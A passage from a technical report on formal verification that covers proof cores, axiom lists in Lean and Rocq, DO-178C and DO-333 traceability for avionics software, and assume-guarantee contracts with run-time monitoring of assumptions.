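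Finding every core is slow. In the Critical Systems Group's tests, the search averaged 59 seconds and took almost 40 minutes at worst, while the proofs averaged 1.3 seconds. A project might reasonably compute one core routinely and run the full search only for its most important requirements.

### What unused clauses reveal

Ghassabani's altitude switch also shows how a core can expose a bad requirement. The first requirements referred to values that the model computes, such as "altimeter 1 is below the threshold". The core left out the clauses that compute these values, so the proof would have succeeded even if the model had used the wrong threshold. Ghassabani rewrote the requirements in terms of the raw altimeter readings.

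After that change, the proofs still did not use the clauses for the switch-off threshold. The draft required the device to be off when both altimeters were above that threshold *and* someone had inhibited the switch, but the *and* should have been *or*. The prover had accepted the incorrect requirement because it was weaker than the correct one. With the correction and a new requirement for heights between the two thresholds, the proofs used every clause.

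That still doesn't mean the requirements were complete. The new requirement alone uses every clause, so the tool would give a full score to a specification with no rules for low or high altitudes. Ghassabani attributes this to clauses that are too coarse. Splitting them would show that the proof doesn't use some of the pieces.

*ProofPulse* (Silva, Martins and Mendes, 2026) applies similar analysis to Dafny, a language where programmers write a routine's preconditions (what must be true when it starts) and postconditions (what it guarantees at the end) alongside its code. The tool highlights code and preconditions that the proof of the postcondition didn't use. In one example, an impossible precondition lets Dafny prove that 2 equals 3. The tool marks the whole body of the routine as unused, which strongly suggests that the precondition contradicts itself.

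Silva and colleagues tested the tool on 252 programs written by language models, using quality labels that people had already assigned. Its result on whether the preconditions were necessary matched the label for 161 of 167 programs. It did much worse on weak postconditions, flagging only 13 of the 34 programs whose postconditions people had judged not to fully capture the intended behaviour. In the other 21, the proof used everything even though the postcondition was too weak.

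The tool also always reports "for all" clauses as unused, even when the proof needs them, because the translation from Dafny to the solver does not keep track of them. Before deleting such a clause, a programmer should rerun the proof without it.

### Axiom lists in proof assistants

In a proof assistant, people write the proof, often with automated help, and a small program checks every step. Two widely used proof assistants, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean, can list the axioms a theorem relies on. According to Rocq's manual, the command "Print Assumptions" displays the axioms, parameters and variables that a theorem depends on. If there are none, it prints "Closed under the global context".

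Lean's "#print axioms" command lists the axioms a theorem uses, including those it uses only through other theorems. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, three standard axioms are harmless, while "sorryAx" indicates that the theorem's proof, or one it depends on, is unfinished. Any other axiom deserves a closer look. An engineer who writes each domain assumption as an axiom can therefore find out which ones a proof used.

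These lists describe one proof, not the theorem itself. For example, "1 = 1 or 1 ≠ 1" follows directly from 1 = 1, but a proof that uses the law of excluded middle adds Lean's axiom of choice to the list. A different proof may avoid an axiom on the list, which is the problem that minimal cores address.

Lean also can't check whether an added axiom is true. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* uses a false axiom to prove that 2 = 5. The axiom would appear on the proof's list of axioms, but a person has to notice that it is false.

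An assumption inside a definition doesn't appear at all. Take the railway crossing from earlier, where the gate needs up to 10 seconds to close and starts to move when the train is 200 metres away. The theorem is that the train covers less than 200 metres in that time. In Lean, an engineer could write:

```
axiom speed : Nat
axiom slow : speed < 20
theorem safe : speed * 10 < 200 := by
  have h := slow
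  omega
```

The axiom list for this theorem includes "slow", the assumption that trains travel at less than 20 metres per second. It also includes "speed", which the file declares without defining. Now suppose the engineer writes this instead:

```
def speed : Nat := 19
theorem safe : speed * 10 < 200 := by decide
```

Lean reports that this theorem doesn't depend on any axioms, but the second version assumes more than the first because every train now travels at exactly 19 metres per second. The engineer could also build an assumption about speed into a type by declaring speeds to be whole numbers below 20. Lean's natural numbers work the same way. A contributor to the Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2025) points out that the existence of zero is an explicit axiom in Peano arithmetic but part of the definition of the natural numbers in Lean. This is harmless in mathematics, but the speed of a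 train on a real railway may not match the definition.

An assumption written as a condition of the theorem ("if the speed is below 20, then...") is also missing from the axiom list, but anyone who reads the theorem can see it. Definitions are harder to audit because they may be several files away. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that someone can name a complicated statement "TheRiemannHypothesis" even though it isn't the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean Language Reference advises readers in doubt to examine the statement and every definition it refers to.

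Tools can help with part of that work. Rocq's "Print All Dependencies" lists definitions as well as axioms, though it doesn't distinguish a definition that describes the world from one that abbreviates a formula. Lean's "comparator" is for proofs from sources the reader doesn't trust, including unreviewed AI-generated ones. It checks that the theorem and all the definitions in its statement match a trusted file. This would stop someone from changing the definition of "speed" to make a proof easier, but if the trusted file already sets the speed to 19, the comparison will succeed.

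### Used but false, or never mentioned

An engineer who computes cores for all of a system's requirements can count how often each assumption appears. An assumption in the "must" group for many requirements deserves the most careful checking, because an error in it would undermine many proofs.

The count doesn't help decide whether an assumption is true. In the reverse-thrust example, the proof needs both domain assumptions and the specification, so all three statements are in the "must" group. The analysis would find nothing wrong, even though the assumption about the wheels turning is false on a flooded runway. Ghassabani and colleagues warn more generally that engineers can constrain the modelled environment so tightly that the proof succeeds but the system won't work in the real one.

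A core also can't include a fact that is missing from the model. The driver trapped between the crossing's barriers wouldn't appear even in the "irrelevant" group, because no clause refers to cars. People have to identify such facts and write them down. For example, the developers of seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel, publish a list of what their proofs assume.

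## What must be traced in avionics certification, and what changes when proof replaces testing?

The seL4 developers chose to publish the assumptions behind their proofs. A company that uses a proof as evidence about an airliner's software has less choice, because under the guidance that aviation regulators accept, it must describe and justify every assumption. The main document is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in November 2011. A company may depart from it if the certification authority agrees to an alternative.

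DO-178C sorts software into five levels by the worst effect a malfunction could have on the aircraft. Level A software, whose malfunction could cause a catastrophe, must meet the most objectives. Level E software has no effect on safety and no objectives to meet.

### From system requirements to object code

Developers who follow DO-178C describe the same software several times in increasing detail, and at each step they have to show how the new description relates to the one above it. Cofer (2012), in *DO-178C*, sets out the objectives for each step. In outline they are:

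| Item | What it is | What the developer must show |
|---|---|---|
| System requirements | what the aircraft system must do | (the work happens outside DO-178C) |
| High-level requirements | what the complete software must do, whatever its internal structure | they comply with the system requirements and trace to them |
| Low-level requirements | what each component must do | they comply with the high-level requirements and trace to them |
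| Source code | what the programmers write | it complies with the low-level requirements and traces to them |
| Executable object code | what the aircraft's computer runs | it complies with both levels of requirements and copes with abnormal inputs |
| Tests | cases, procedures and results | they cover every requirement at both levels, and the results are correct |

In the reverse-thrust example, a high-level requirement would be that the software enables reverse thrust if and only if it receives pulses. A low-level requirement might state how one routine counts the pulses.

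Compliance and traceability are separate objectives. A routine traces to a requirement if someone has recorded that it is meant to implement that requirement, and it complies only if it implements the requirement correctly. These records, called trace data, also connect requirements to test cases, test cases to the procedures that run them, and procedures to results.

The depth of the traceability chain depends on the software level. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, reconstructed the argument implicit in DO-178C. For level D, the second-lowest of the five, their argument goes straight from the high-level requirements to the object code. Level C adds the low-level requirements and the software's architecture. An auditor of level D software may therefore find no recorded reason for an individual routine.

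Auditors follow the links down from each requirement to see whether the developers dropped it, and up from each piece of code to see whether anyone asked for it. Brown, Delseny and colleagues, in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, explain how a proof could supply both kinds of evidence. For the downward direction, the developer proves that the lower-level items fully satisfy the requirement above them, and for the upward direction, shows that each of those items is necessary to satisfy something above it.

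The minimal cores of the previous section could help with the upward check, but requiring every clause to be "necessary" works poorly for a design with deliberate redundancy. An auditor would have to accept any clause that appears in at least one minimal core. Otherwise, the altitude switch's second altimeter would count as a fault.

### Requirements with nothing above them

Suppose the designers of the reverse-thrust software decide to ignore wheel pulses until they have lasted for two seconds, so that electrical noise can't unlock the reversers in flight. No system requirement includes a delay, so the two-second delay is a derived requirement, meaning that the designers introduced it and it does not trace directly to anything at a higher level.

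An aircraft rolling at 150 knots covers about 150 metres in two seconds. Whether it can spare that distance depends on runway lengths and braking performance, which the software team may never have studied, so the two seconds may look like a detail to them. The upward trace doesn't help them either, because it ends at the derived requirement. DO-178C therefore has an objective for developers to pass their derived requirements to the people who carry out the system safety assessment. Brown and colleagues note that formal methods can't show that a derived requirement is correctly defined or has a reason for existing, so somebody still has to review it.

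DO-178C depends on that safety assessment for much more than derived requirements. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway describe it as a standard about correctness, meaning whether software behaves as specified. It excludes all safety analysis and assumes that the software's requirements came from a sound analysis of the whole system. In *Explicate ’78*, the same researchers had to state this as an assumption of the entire argument. Without it, showing that the software is correct doesn't show that it is acceptably safe.

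The usual guide to the system-level work is ARP4754, from the engineering society SAE International, whose current revision, ARP4754B, dates from December 2023. It distinguishes verification, which checks whether a system meets its requirements, from validation, which checks whether the requirements and assumptions are right. Engineers are supposed to state their assumptions, pass them on to the people who rely on them, and justify them with data. Where a wrong assumption could do serious harm, they can also show that the design limits the consequences.

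Most of what this report calls W belongs at this level. For the A320 at Warsaw, validation would mean producing evidence that an aircraft moving on the runway has at least 6,300 kg on each main leg, even after a fast landing in a crosswind. An assumption about how quickly pilots respond to a malfunction, like the one involved in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, also belongs here. Auditors checking the software under DO-178C could find every link in place without questioning either assumption.

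### Offering a proof as evidence

The previous edition, DO-178B, mentioned formal methods only briefly, as a possible alternative. Companies had to persuade the authorities to accept them case by case, as Airbus did for the A380. DO-333, a supplement published with DO-178C, sets out what a developer must provide to replace some tests, but not all, with proofs.

A developer who uses DO-333 must show that the notation has a precise mathematical meaning and that the method of analysis is sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it may be false. The developer must also describe and justify all assumptions, such as limits on the range of the data or the behaviour of the target computer.

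If the developer has translated an English requirement into a formula, people must check that the formula is a conservative representation of the English, meaning that whatever is true of the formal version is also true of the original. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (Joyce, 2011) illustrates this with a controller that switches electrical power on and off in response to three inputs, x, y and z. It gives two simplified models that leave out y. Both imply that once x has turned the power on, it stays on until the next z, which is true of the real controller. But one also implies that after z the power stays off until the next x, which is false, presumably because y can turn the power on as well. An engineer who relied on that model could "prove" that a wire was safe to touch when it might be live.

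As in the lift example, the formula's role determines which mismatches are harmless. A formula that the developer is proving must not be weaker than the English, and one that the proof relies on must not be stronger.

Even Joyce, who belonged to the subgroup that drafted DO-333, found it unclear what would count as an acceptable demonstration that a model is conservative. In practice, projects usually rely on independent review. Cofer describes a project at the avionics company Rockwell Collins that verified the software deciding which application appears in each window of a cockpit display. The engineers stored every English requirement in a database with one or more temporal logic formulas. Reviewers who hadn't written the formulas compared them with the English. A model checker then checked the design against 563 properties, and the project found 98 errors.

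An example shows what such a reviewer has to look for. AdaCore's *Compliance with DO-178C/ED-12C Guidance*, a booklet from a company that sells verification tools, rewrites an example from DO-333 in SPARK, a programming language designed for proof. The English requirement is to verify that a whole zone of flash memory holds 0xFF (255). The formal version treats the memory as 32-bit words and compares each word with 0xFF. This translation is right if the English refers to words. If it refers to bytes, a correctly initialised word contains four 0xFF bytes and reads 0xFFFFFFFF, so the routine would report a failure on good memory. The proof would succeed in both cases, because the code and the formula make the same comparison.

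### What replaces structural coverage

Developers who rely on tests have to measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests exercised. A gap in coverage may mean that a test or a written requirement is missing, or that the code shouldn't be there.

A proof doesn't run the code, so it has no coverage to measure. For any requirement it establishes, it accounts for every possible input. But this alone would leave the developer without the other benefits of the measurement, since a proof of the stated requirements may reveal neither a forgotten requirement nor code that serves no purpose. DO-333 substitutes four activities:

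| Activity | What an auditor sees | What stays manual |
|---|---|---|
| Complete coverage of each requirement | a proof result for each requirement, and the assumptions with their justifications | justifying assumptions about the world |
| Completeness of the set of requirements | a check that the requirements specify an output for every input condition | reviewing whether they express the intended function |
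| Detection of unintended data flow | a list of the inputs that each output may depend on, compared with the code | deciding which dependencies are intended |
| Detection of extraneous code | the record of a review | most or all of the search |

Assumptions have to be stated explicitly during the activity that covers each requirement. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, give the range of values from a sensor as a typical example, and want the developer to know, understand and justify every such assumption. An auditor should ask where the list of assumptions came from. AdaCore remarks that assumptions are easy to identify in SPARK because they are typically assertions that the tool couldn't prove, or places where SPARK code meets code in another language. That list is useful, and tests or reviews can deal with the items on it, but it includes only assumptions that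 can be found in the program. The assumption that wheels turn whenever an aircraft moves along the runway may not appear there at all.

To show that the requirements are complete, the developer must demonstrate that they specify the required output for all input conditions, and the required input conditions for all outputs. If the requirements divide the inputs into cases, a tool can check that the cases don't overlap, that together they cover all inputs, and that each case mentions each output. Moy and Ledinot add a manual review, because a case can mention an output without specifying its value.

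AdaCore's booklet unintentionally gives an example of an incomplete postcondition, for a routine that replaces every occurrence of X in an array with Y. The postcondition states that wherever the old array held X, the new one holds Y. It mentions the only output and applies to every permitted input, but it doesn't constrain the other elements. A routine that replaced X with Y and halved all the other numbers would satisfy it. A reviewer could spot the omission by comparing the formula with the word "replace".

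The data flow check wouldn't catch this fault either, since the new array is supposed to depend on the old array, X and Y, and the faulty routine uses nothing else. The check is better at finding a connection that shouldn't exist, such as a brake command that depends on a cabin temperature. In SPARK, the programmer declares which inputs may influence each output, and the tool compares the declaration with the code. The tool doesn't check the declaration against the design, so someone has to do that.

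Extraneous code is code that doesn't trace to any requirement, and DO-333 leaves its detection to review or to analysis "other than formal". Moy and Ledinot explain that, because of a limit on what tools can compute, any tool that doesn't produce too many false alarms will miss some extraneous code, and that DO-178C doesn't accept a tool that can miss what it is supposed to find. The earlier activities reduce the reviewer's work. If the requirements specify every output, and the proof shows that all reachable code respects them, any extraneous code left to find can never run.

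That argument depends on the completeness check. Under the draft supplement that Brown and colleagues described, a developer who couldn't demonstrate completeness had to go back to structural coverage analysis. Joyce feared that this could mean almost as much testing as before. The subgroup also concluded that coverage of a component could practically be established by proof or by testing, but not by a mixture. A project can still use both methods by proving some components and testing others.

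A formal check covers only the stated intention. Moy and Ledinot concede that formal methods can't solve the general problem of detecting all missing requirements. The railway crossing's requirements could pass the completeness check even if they omitted the car on the rails.

### Does the proof survive compilation?

Testers run the object code, so their results apply directly to the code that runs on the aircraft. Most proofs of what a program does are about its source code, which a compiler could mistranslate. DO-333 therefore adds an objective requiring developers who rely on source-level proofs to show that the proved properties still hold in the object code.

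Companies could do this by examining the compiler thoroughly enough to trust it, but Moy and Ledinot report that they rarely do because it takes too much effort. More often they study the compiler's output. Restrictions on the programming language and suitable compiler settings keep the object code close in structure to the source, so that an engineer can trace one to the other. Engineers at Airbus also analyse how each compiler option affects the object code.

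AdaCore still calls this an open topic. A traceability study can identify object code with no counterpart in the source, but the developer also needs to know that the rest behaves correctly. AdaCore proposes instead that developers turn the proved contracts into run-time checks, then repeat the tests based on higher-level requirements. If no check fails, they have some evidence that the compiler preserved the contracts, but only for the inputs in those tests. If they remove the checks before delivery, the delivered executable also differs from the one they tested.

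### Airbus, Dassault and the NASA case studies

Airbus began moving formal verification from research projects to its software teams in 2001. Its method, called unit proof, replaced some of the unit testing for critical software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. An engineer writes the low-level requirements for each C function as a contract of preconditions and postconditions, and records the intended data flow. Once the code is written, a tool extracts the actual data flow for comparison and tries to prove that each function meets its contract.

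Airbus uses both tools and people to cover the four activities. The theorem prover checks that each contract specifies a behaviour for all possible inputs, and engineers then read the contracts to confirm that they give an accurate value for every output. An independent reviewer searches for unreachable code. The high-level requirements remain in ordinary language, so Airbus still tests the integrated software, including its timing and interaction with the hardware. Traceability is therefore formal between the low-level requirements and the source code, but depends on people and tests between the low-level requirements and the requirements above them.

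Dassault Aviation's experiments, which started in 2004, deal more directly with assumptions. A tool generates the flight control software for its Falcon business jets from a graphical model, producing C code in units of about 50,000 lines. The model works properly only if a few hundred assertions always hold, most of them limits on the numbers it passes to library functions. Engineers used to argue by hand that no external input, normal or abnormal, could violate the assertions, because testing what happens when an internal assertion fails was costly and inconclusive.

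Dassault proved these assumptions instead. Abstract interpretation, which calculates the range of values each variable could take without running the program, proved about 85% of them, and theorem provers proved the rest. To cover abnormal inputs, the engineers widened the input ranges in the analysis, so the proof assumes less about what the sensors deliver. Peer reviewers still have to judge whether the set of assertions is complete. That is relatively easy here, since 90% of the typical assertions just set an upper and lower limit.

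Both companies report savings, mainly when they repeat the analysis after a change. Dassault needed about a person-month to set up the analysis and then saved roughly a person-month on each software release. These figures come from the companies' own engineers and measure effort, so they don't show whether proof found more wrong assumptions than the manual work it replaced.

*DO-333 Case Studies*, by Cofer and Miller, gives companies without this experience a public example. NASA commissioned the work in 2012 because it expected developers and certifiers to need more guidance than DO-333 provides. The three studies apply theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to a two-channel flight guidance system, and show what evidence each method could contribute. Cofer and Miller did not attempt a complete certification, so the studies show what a developer could submit but not how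 an authority would judge it.

### How good is the evidence that the rules work?

Supporters of DO-178 can point to a good record. Moy and Ledinot wrote in 2013 that no fatality had resulted from a faulty implementation of software requirements since DO-178B appeared in 1992. This claim does not cover deaths caused by software that correctly implemented a bad requirement. Moy and Ledinot also say that the errors found in systems in service tend to be in the requirements rather than the code.

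Graydon and Holloway doubt that the record can show much about the standard. Careful companies might follow the rules and produce safe software without the rules being what makes it safe. Several participants in a workshop they organised in 2014 thought that the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without the standards. Serious failures are also so rare that measuring a difference would take an enormous number of flying hours. Graydon and Holloway conclude that there is little compelling evidence that such standards work, though this is not evidence that the standards are ineffective.

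When Holloway and Graydon reconstructed DO-178C's argument, they often found no explanation of why meeting a group of objectives should be enough. For the step from system requirements to high-level requirements at level D, they could write only that showing compliance, accuracy, consistency and traceability is sufficient. DO-178C doesn't define "accuracy", so they had to add the assumption that it is defined elsewhere.

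Graydon and Holloway warn that if nobody knows why a standard works, an apparently harmless change in practice could remove whatever was providing the safety. Replacing tests with proof might be such a change. A test on real equipment can expose a false assumption by accident, for instance when a sensor returns a value that its manual rules out. A proof that assumes the manual's range is correct does not cover that value. The duty to justify each assumption is meant to compensate for this, and the hardware tests that Airbus kept provide some further protection.

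In *Traceability gap analysis for assessing the conformance of software traceability*, Rempel, Mäder and colleagues (2015) give more direct evidence on whether projects keep the links that the rules require. They summarise a method that extracts from a guideline the required document types and the links between them. A program then compares these requirements with a project's trace data and reports missing paths, redundant links and inconsistencies. They examined seven safety-critical systems, and none fully conformed to its guideline.

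Medical devices show a similar pattern. Rempel (2016), in *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability*, describes an earlier analysis of the trace data that companies submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration for device approval. All the companies had tried to follow the agency's guidance, but almost all the submissions had serious deficiencies. Some paths and links were missing, and other links connected items at such different levels of detail that a reader could hardly tell why they were linked. Rempel attributes much of the trouble to timing, since project teams rarely plan their links and often add them as an afterthought.

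Seven systems are a small sample, and an airliner's software may get stricter scrutiny than a medical device's. But a program that looks for missing and redundant links sets a fairly low standard, because it doesn't compare the meanings of the linked items. A project could pass this audit with the flash-memory mistake still in its specification.

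## How do assume-guarantee contracts pass assumptions between components?

Different companies often build the parts of an aircraft or a car, and each part works only if the others behave as its designers expect. For example, a company that verifies a brake controller has to make an assumption about the accuracy of another company's position sensor. If that assumption stays in the first company's files, engineers might not compare it with the sensor's real accuracy until both parts are in the car. An assume-guarantee contract records the assumptions a component depends on and what the component guarantees if they hold, so engineers can make the comparison before they build anything.

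### Satisfaction, refinement and composition

*A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone, 2007) sets out the mathematics for a European project intended to let separate teams design parts of one system at the same time. It describes everything as sets of runs, where a run is one complete history of the system's variables. A contract is a pair (A, G), where A is the set of runs in which the assumption holds and G is the set in which the guarantee holds.

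A component M, which they treat as the set of runs it can produce, satisfies the contract if

M ∩ A ⊆ G

A component satisfies a contract if the guarantee G holds whenever the assumption A holds. Runs outside A can't violate the contract, so engineers can add all of them to G without changing which components satisfy it. Refinement and composition both use this enlarged G. Benveniste and colleagues call the resulting contract the canonical form.

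Refinement determines when one contract can replace another. (A, G) refines (A′, G′) if

A ⊇ A′ and G ⊆ G′

so the replacement must assume no more and guarantee no less. Suppose a sensor guarantees a position error of at most 0.5 m in any light. A sensor that guarantees 0.3 m in any light refines it. A sensor that guarantees 0.1 m, but only in daylight, does not, because another component may need it at night.

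Composition gives the contract for two connected components:

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

The pair guarantees everything that either component guarantees. The first term of its assumption, A₁ ∩ A₂, requires the surroundings to provide everything that either component assumes. The second term relaxes this by adding the runs that cannot happen while both components meet their guarantees. If the second component's guarantee already excludes every run that would break the first one's assumption, the surroundings don't have to.

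### A brake controller and its sensor

For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s might have to stop within 52 m of a braking point. Under full braking it needs v²/(2μg) metres, where v is its speed, μ is the friction coefficient between tyres and road, and g is 9.81 m/s². With μ = 0.4, that is 400/7.848, or about 51 m. If the car's reported position is wrong by 0.5 m, the controller may brake half a metre late, which brings the total to about 51.5 m.

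| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Brake controller | position error of at most 0.5 m; friction coefficient of at least 0.4 | the car stops within 52 m |
| Position sensor | nothing | position error of at most 0.3 m |

The position error is internal to the pair, so it shouldn't appear in the combined contract. Benveniste and colleagues remove a variable from an assumption by requiring the assumption to hold for every value of that variable. Here, the assumption holds automatically for errors above 0.3 m, because those errors would violate the sensor's guarantee. For errors up to 0.3 m, it holds only if the friction coefficient μ is at least 0.4. The combined assumption is therefore μ ≥ 0.4. The sensor has discharged the controller's assumption about position error, but no component has discharged its assumption about friction.

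On an icy road with μ = 0.2, the car needs about 102 m to stop, so it doesn't stop in time. Both components still satisfy their contracts because this run lies outside the assumption A.

Each assumption in a system either matches some component's guarantee, in which case a tool can check the match, or becomes a top-level assumption, as the friction assumption does. An auditor can read the top-level assumptions as a list without opening the design of any component, and the project can copy them into an assumption register. If the sensor needed a clear view of the sky, that assumption would be on the list too.

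The list contains only what the engineers wrote into the contracts. The guarantee of 52 m leaves about half a metre to spare, which the car covers in less than 0.03 seconds, so the brakes must reach full force almost at once. The road must also be level, since the car would need about 58 m to stop on a 5% downhill slope. Any proof that the controller meets its contract must use a model of the car with both assumptions built in, but they don't reach the top level because they aren't in A.

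Published guarantees often have similar gaps. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers about software that controls physical equipment. They labelled each assumption by subject; 53.8% of the labels concerned the mathematical model and 8.5% concerned sensing and perception. Assumptions about perception were scarce even for safety guarantees, where an undetected obstacle could matter most.

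### Circular reasoning

Components often depend on each other in a loop. *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System* (Backes, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with two components that both assume their input is positive and guarantee that their output is positive. If each one's output is the other's input, both could send −1. Neither assumption would then hold, so neither component would have broken its contract. An engineer who used each guarantee to discharge the other component's assumption would wrongly conclude that both outputs are always positive.

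Induction over time avoids this mistake. AGREE, the tool that Backes and colleagues use, puts the components in a fixed order. At each time step, it must prove a component's assumption using only these facts:

- The assumptions about the whole system's surroundings have held up to now.
- Every component kept its guarantee at all earlier steps.
- The components earlier in the order are also keeping theirs at this step.

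No two components can then justify each other within the same step. In the example, the first component in the order can rely only on what the second one sent earlier. If the second one's output arrives instantly, the proof correctly fails. If it arrives one step late, the first component's current input is the second one's previous output, which was positive if the proof held at the previous step. At the first step there is no earlier output, so the engineer has to show separately that the starting value is positive.

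After proving that the components' assumptions hold, AGREE proves that the components' guarantees, together with the system-level assumptions, imply the system's guarantee. It can then repeat the procedure inside each component.

### AGREE on a flight control system

Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota developed AGREE for models in AADL, a language for describing the architecture of embedded systems. Engineers attach contracts to the components of a model, and AGREE passes the proofs to a model checker such as JKind. Proving one level of the architecture at a time can be much faster. In Rockwell Collins' *Compositional Reasoning for Architectural Models* (2016), analyzing a drug infusion pump as a single model took more than an hour, and the tool proved only 12 of 19 properties. With contracts between the components, the analysis took 4 minutes and 33 seconds.

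Backes and colleagues applied AGREE to a NASA flight control system with four computers that check one another. They wrote 32 guarantees for five types of component. AGREE proved the contract for the whole system in 7 seconds and the contract that all four computers share in 115 seconds. The work exposed several faults in the requirements:

- One rule told the software how to combine four sensor readings if their spread was less than a tolerance, and another covered a spread greater than the tolerance. Neither covered a spread exactly equal to it.
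- When two sensors disagreed, the requirement was to use a third value. The design sometimes averaged the third value with one of the two sensors. The domain experts decided that the design was right and the requirement should change.
- An actuator's gain had to be 0 if its command had failed and 1 if the computer's data link had failed. No software can do both when both have failed. The engineers who wrote the requirements and those who formalised them had all missed this.

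AGREE found the last fault with a realizability check, which tests whether any component could meet the contract for every permitted input. Such checks matter because a proof can be worthless if it relies on a contract that no component can meet. *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* reports that such contracts had already led to incorrect "proofs" in industry and in classrooms.

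 The same 2015 paper adds that engineers who want a proof to succeed may change a component's requirements until nobody could build it.

Translating the requirements was harder than proving them. One requirement called for a certain handling rating after a failure, which is a pilot's subjective judgement. Backes and colleagues replaced it with properties they considered necessary for good handling, such as a limit on the average signal sent to each actuator. These properties are weaker than the original requirement, so the proof doesn't show that the aircraft handles well. Another replacement, as written in English, is that the number of computers with a *failed* output component steadily decreases. Its formula requires that the number of *valid* signals never increases, which is nearly the opposite. The formula makes more sense because a failed unit should stay failed, and an auditor who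 compared the two could correct the English.

An auditor should also look for assumptions outside the contracts. AGREE lets engineers add assertions about how a component works, and it uses them without checking whether they follow from anything else. The analysis also assumed that all the components run on the same clock. The system's designers thought this was reasonable, but the proof relies on it being true of the hardware.

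### Contracts for a missing component

In AGREE, engineers write every contract and the tool checks that they fit together. *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) instead presents a method that computes contracts for a class of requirements about behaviour over time. In one example, an emergency braking system has a supervisor, a vehicle and a component that predicts the distance to an obstacle. The method removes the internal signals, so the combined contract mentions only the obstacle's distance, the traffic warnings and the predicted clearance. The computed assumption may place stricter conditions on the surroundings than the system needs, because the method gives up some precision to keep the result sound and in a standard form.

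The example also shows how a guarantee can depend on an unstated assumption. The vehicle contract guarantees a speed within 0.5 m/s of the commanded speed at the next time step. This might not hold on ice, but none of the three contracts mentions friction, so the combined contract can't either.

Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026), in *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, compute the contract for a component that doesn't exist yet from the contracts of the whole system and the existing components. They use an operation called the quotient, which gives the least restrictive contract for the missing component that still lets the system work. This contract includes the other components' assumptions as obligations.

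The case study is a simulated warehouse robot that must reach a dock while staying at least 0.40 m from a worker. The missing component is the controller that sets the robot's speed and turning rate. The camera system can locate the worker accurately only if the robot turns at no more than 0.8 radians per second while the worker is in view. A designer who knew only the robot's mission would have no reason to respect that limit.

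The researchers tested 384 possible designs against two requirements. The first was the computed contract, rewritten in terms of signals available to the controller. It admitted 12 designs, all of which were safe when the other components performed as badly as their contracts allow. The second requirement described only the mission and admitted 112 designs, 88 of which were unsafe under the same conditions. Tests with ideal stand-ins for the other components could not distinguish safe designs from unsafe ones, because an ideal sensor has no assumptions to violate.

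Standard trials did not reveal the difference either. A language model chose designs from the menu, and one unsafe design it chose kept the worker safe in all 30 standard trials of the full simulation. When the researchers searched for difficult conditions that the contracts still allowed, that design came too close to the worker in 6 of 22 trials, once to within 0.14 m. The design chosen under the computed contract stayed more than 1.4 m away.

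The model also chose a safe design when its instructions listed the other components' limits in plain English. That was a single choice, but it suggests that much of the benefit may come from simply telling the designer about the assumptions. The quotient still helps because it collects them automatically and updates them when a neighbour's contract changes. But it relies on those contracts being true, and when Damera and colleagues measured the existing components, they had to change four of the stated limits and repair one component.

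### Monitoring assumptions at run time

When no component discharges an assumption, engineers can check it while the system operates. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes this as adding a second guarantee to the contract. The component still delivers guarantee G if assumption A holds, and it now also raises an alarm if A fails.

A program that calculates the length of a journey from GPS readings illustrates the method. It assumes that each line of input contains a time, a latitude and a longitude, with sensible values and times in order. One version reads the input number by number and ignores line breaks. Another reads a line at a time and takes the first three numbers. The monitor is inside the program, so it checks only the values the program receives.

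| Change in the input | Program that reads numbers | Program that reads lines |
|---|---|---|
| A new sensor adds altitude to each line | wrong values, and probably a stream of alarms | correct result, no alarm |
| The line breaks disappear | correct result, no alarm | **wrong result, no alarm** |

In the last case the program reads only the first point of the journey, which looks normal. Before deployment, Sokolsky and colleagues had checked that valid input would never trigger an alarm in either monitor. That check doesn't show that invalid input will trigger one. They suggest ending the input with a count of the points, so that the monitor could detect missing ones.

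An alarm also has to come early enough to be useful. If the alarm that the friction coefficient is 0.2 comes only when the car starts to brake at 20 m/s, the car can't stop within 52 m. With an earlier alarm, it could slow to 14 m/s beforehand and still stop within that distance. A monitor can check only the conditions that somebody listed.

Monitoring can also help show who is responsible for a failure. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies contracts to language-model agents and records failed assumptions separately from broken guarantees. Whoever writes the contract has to place each condition correctly in either the assumption or the guarantee. For example, a customer's refund request belongs in the guarantee because it creates a duty for the agent. If it were an assumption, the agent's environment would appear to be at fault whenever no request arrived.

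### Inferring assumptions from a component

Engineers may not know what a complicated component needs. A tool called EPIcuRus tries to work it out from a simulation model of the component and a requirement:

1. It runs many simulations and records which inputs meet the requirement.
2. It learns a condition that separates the good inputs from the bad ones.
3. It asks a model checker to prove that the component meets the requirement whenever the condition holds. If the proof fails, it runs more simulations and tries again.

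For the brake controller, an ideal version of this process would find that a friction coefficient of about 0.396 is enough, slightly less than the 0.4 in the contract.

*Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (Gaaloul, Menghi and colleagues, 2021) improved the second step with genetic programming, which repeatedly combines and alters formulas and keeps the best. The new version found a provable assumption for 31 of 32 combinations of requirements and input patterns, compared with 26 for the earlier version, which used decision trees, and 22 for random search.

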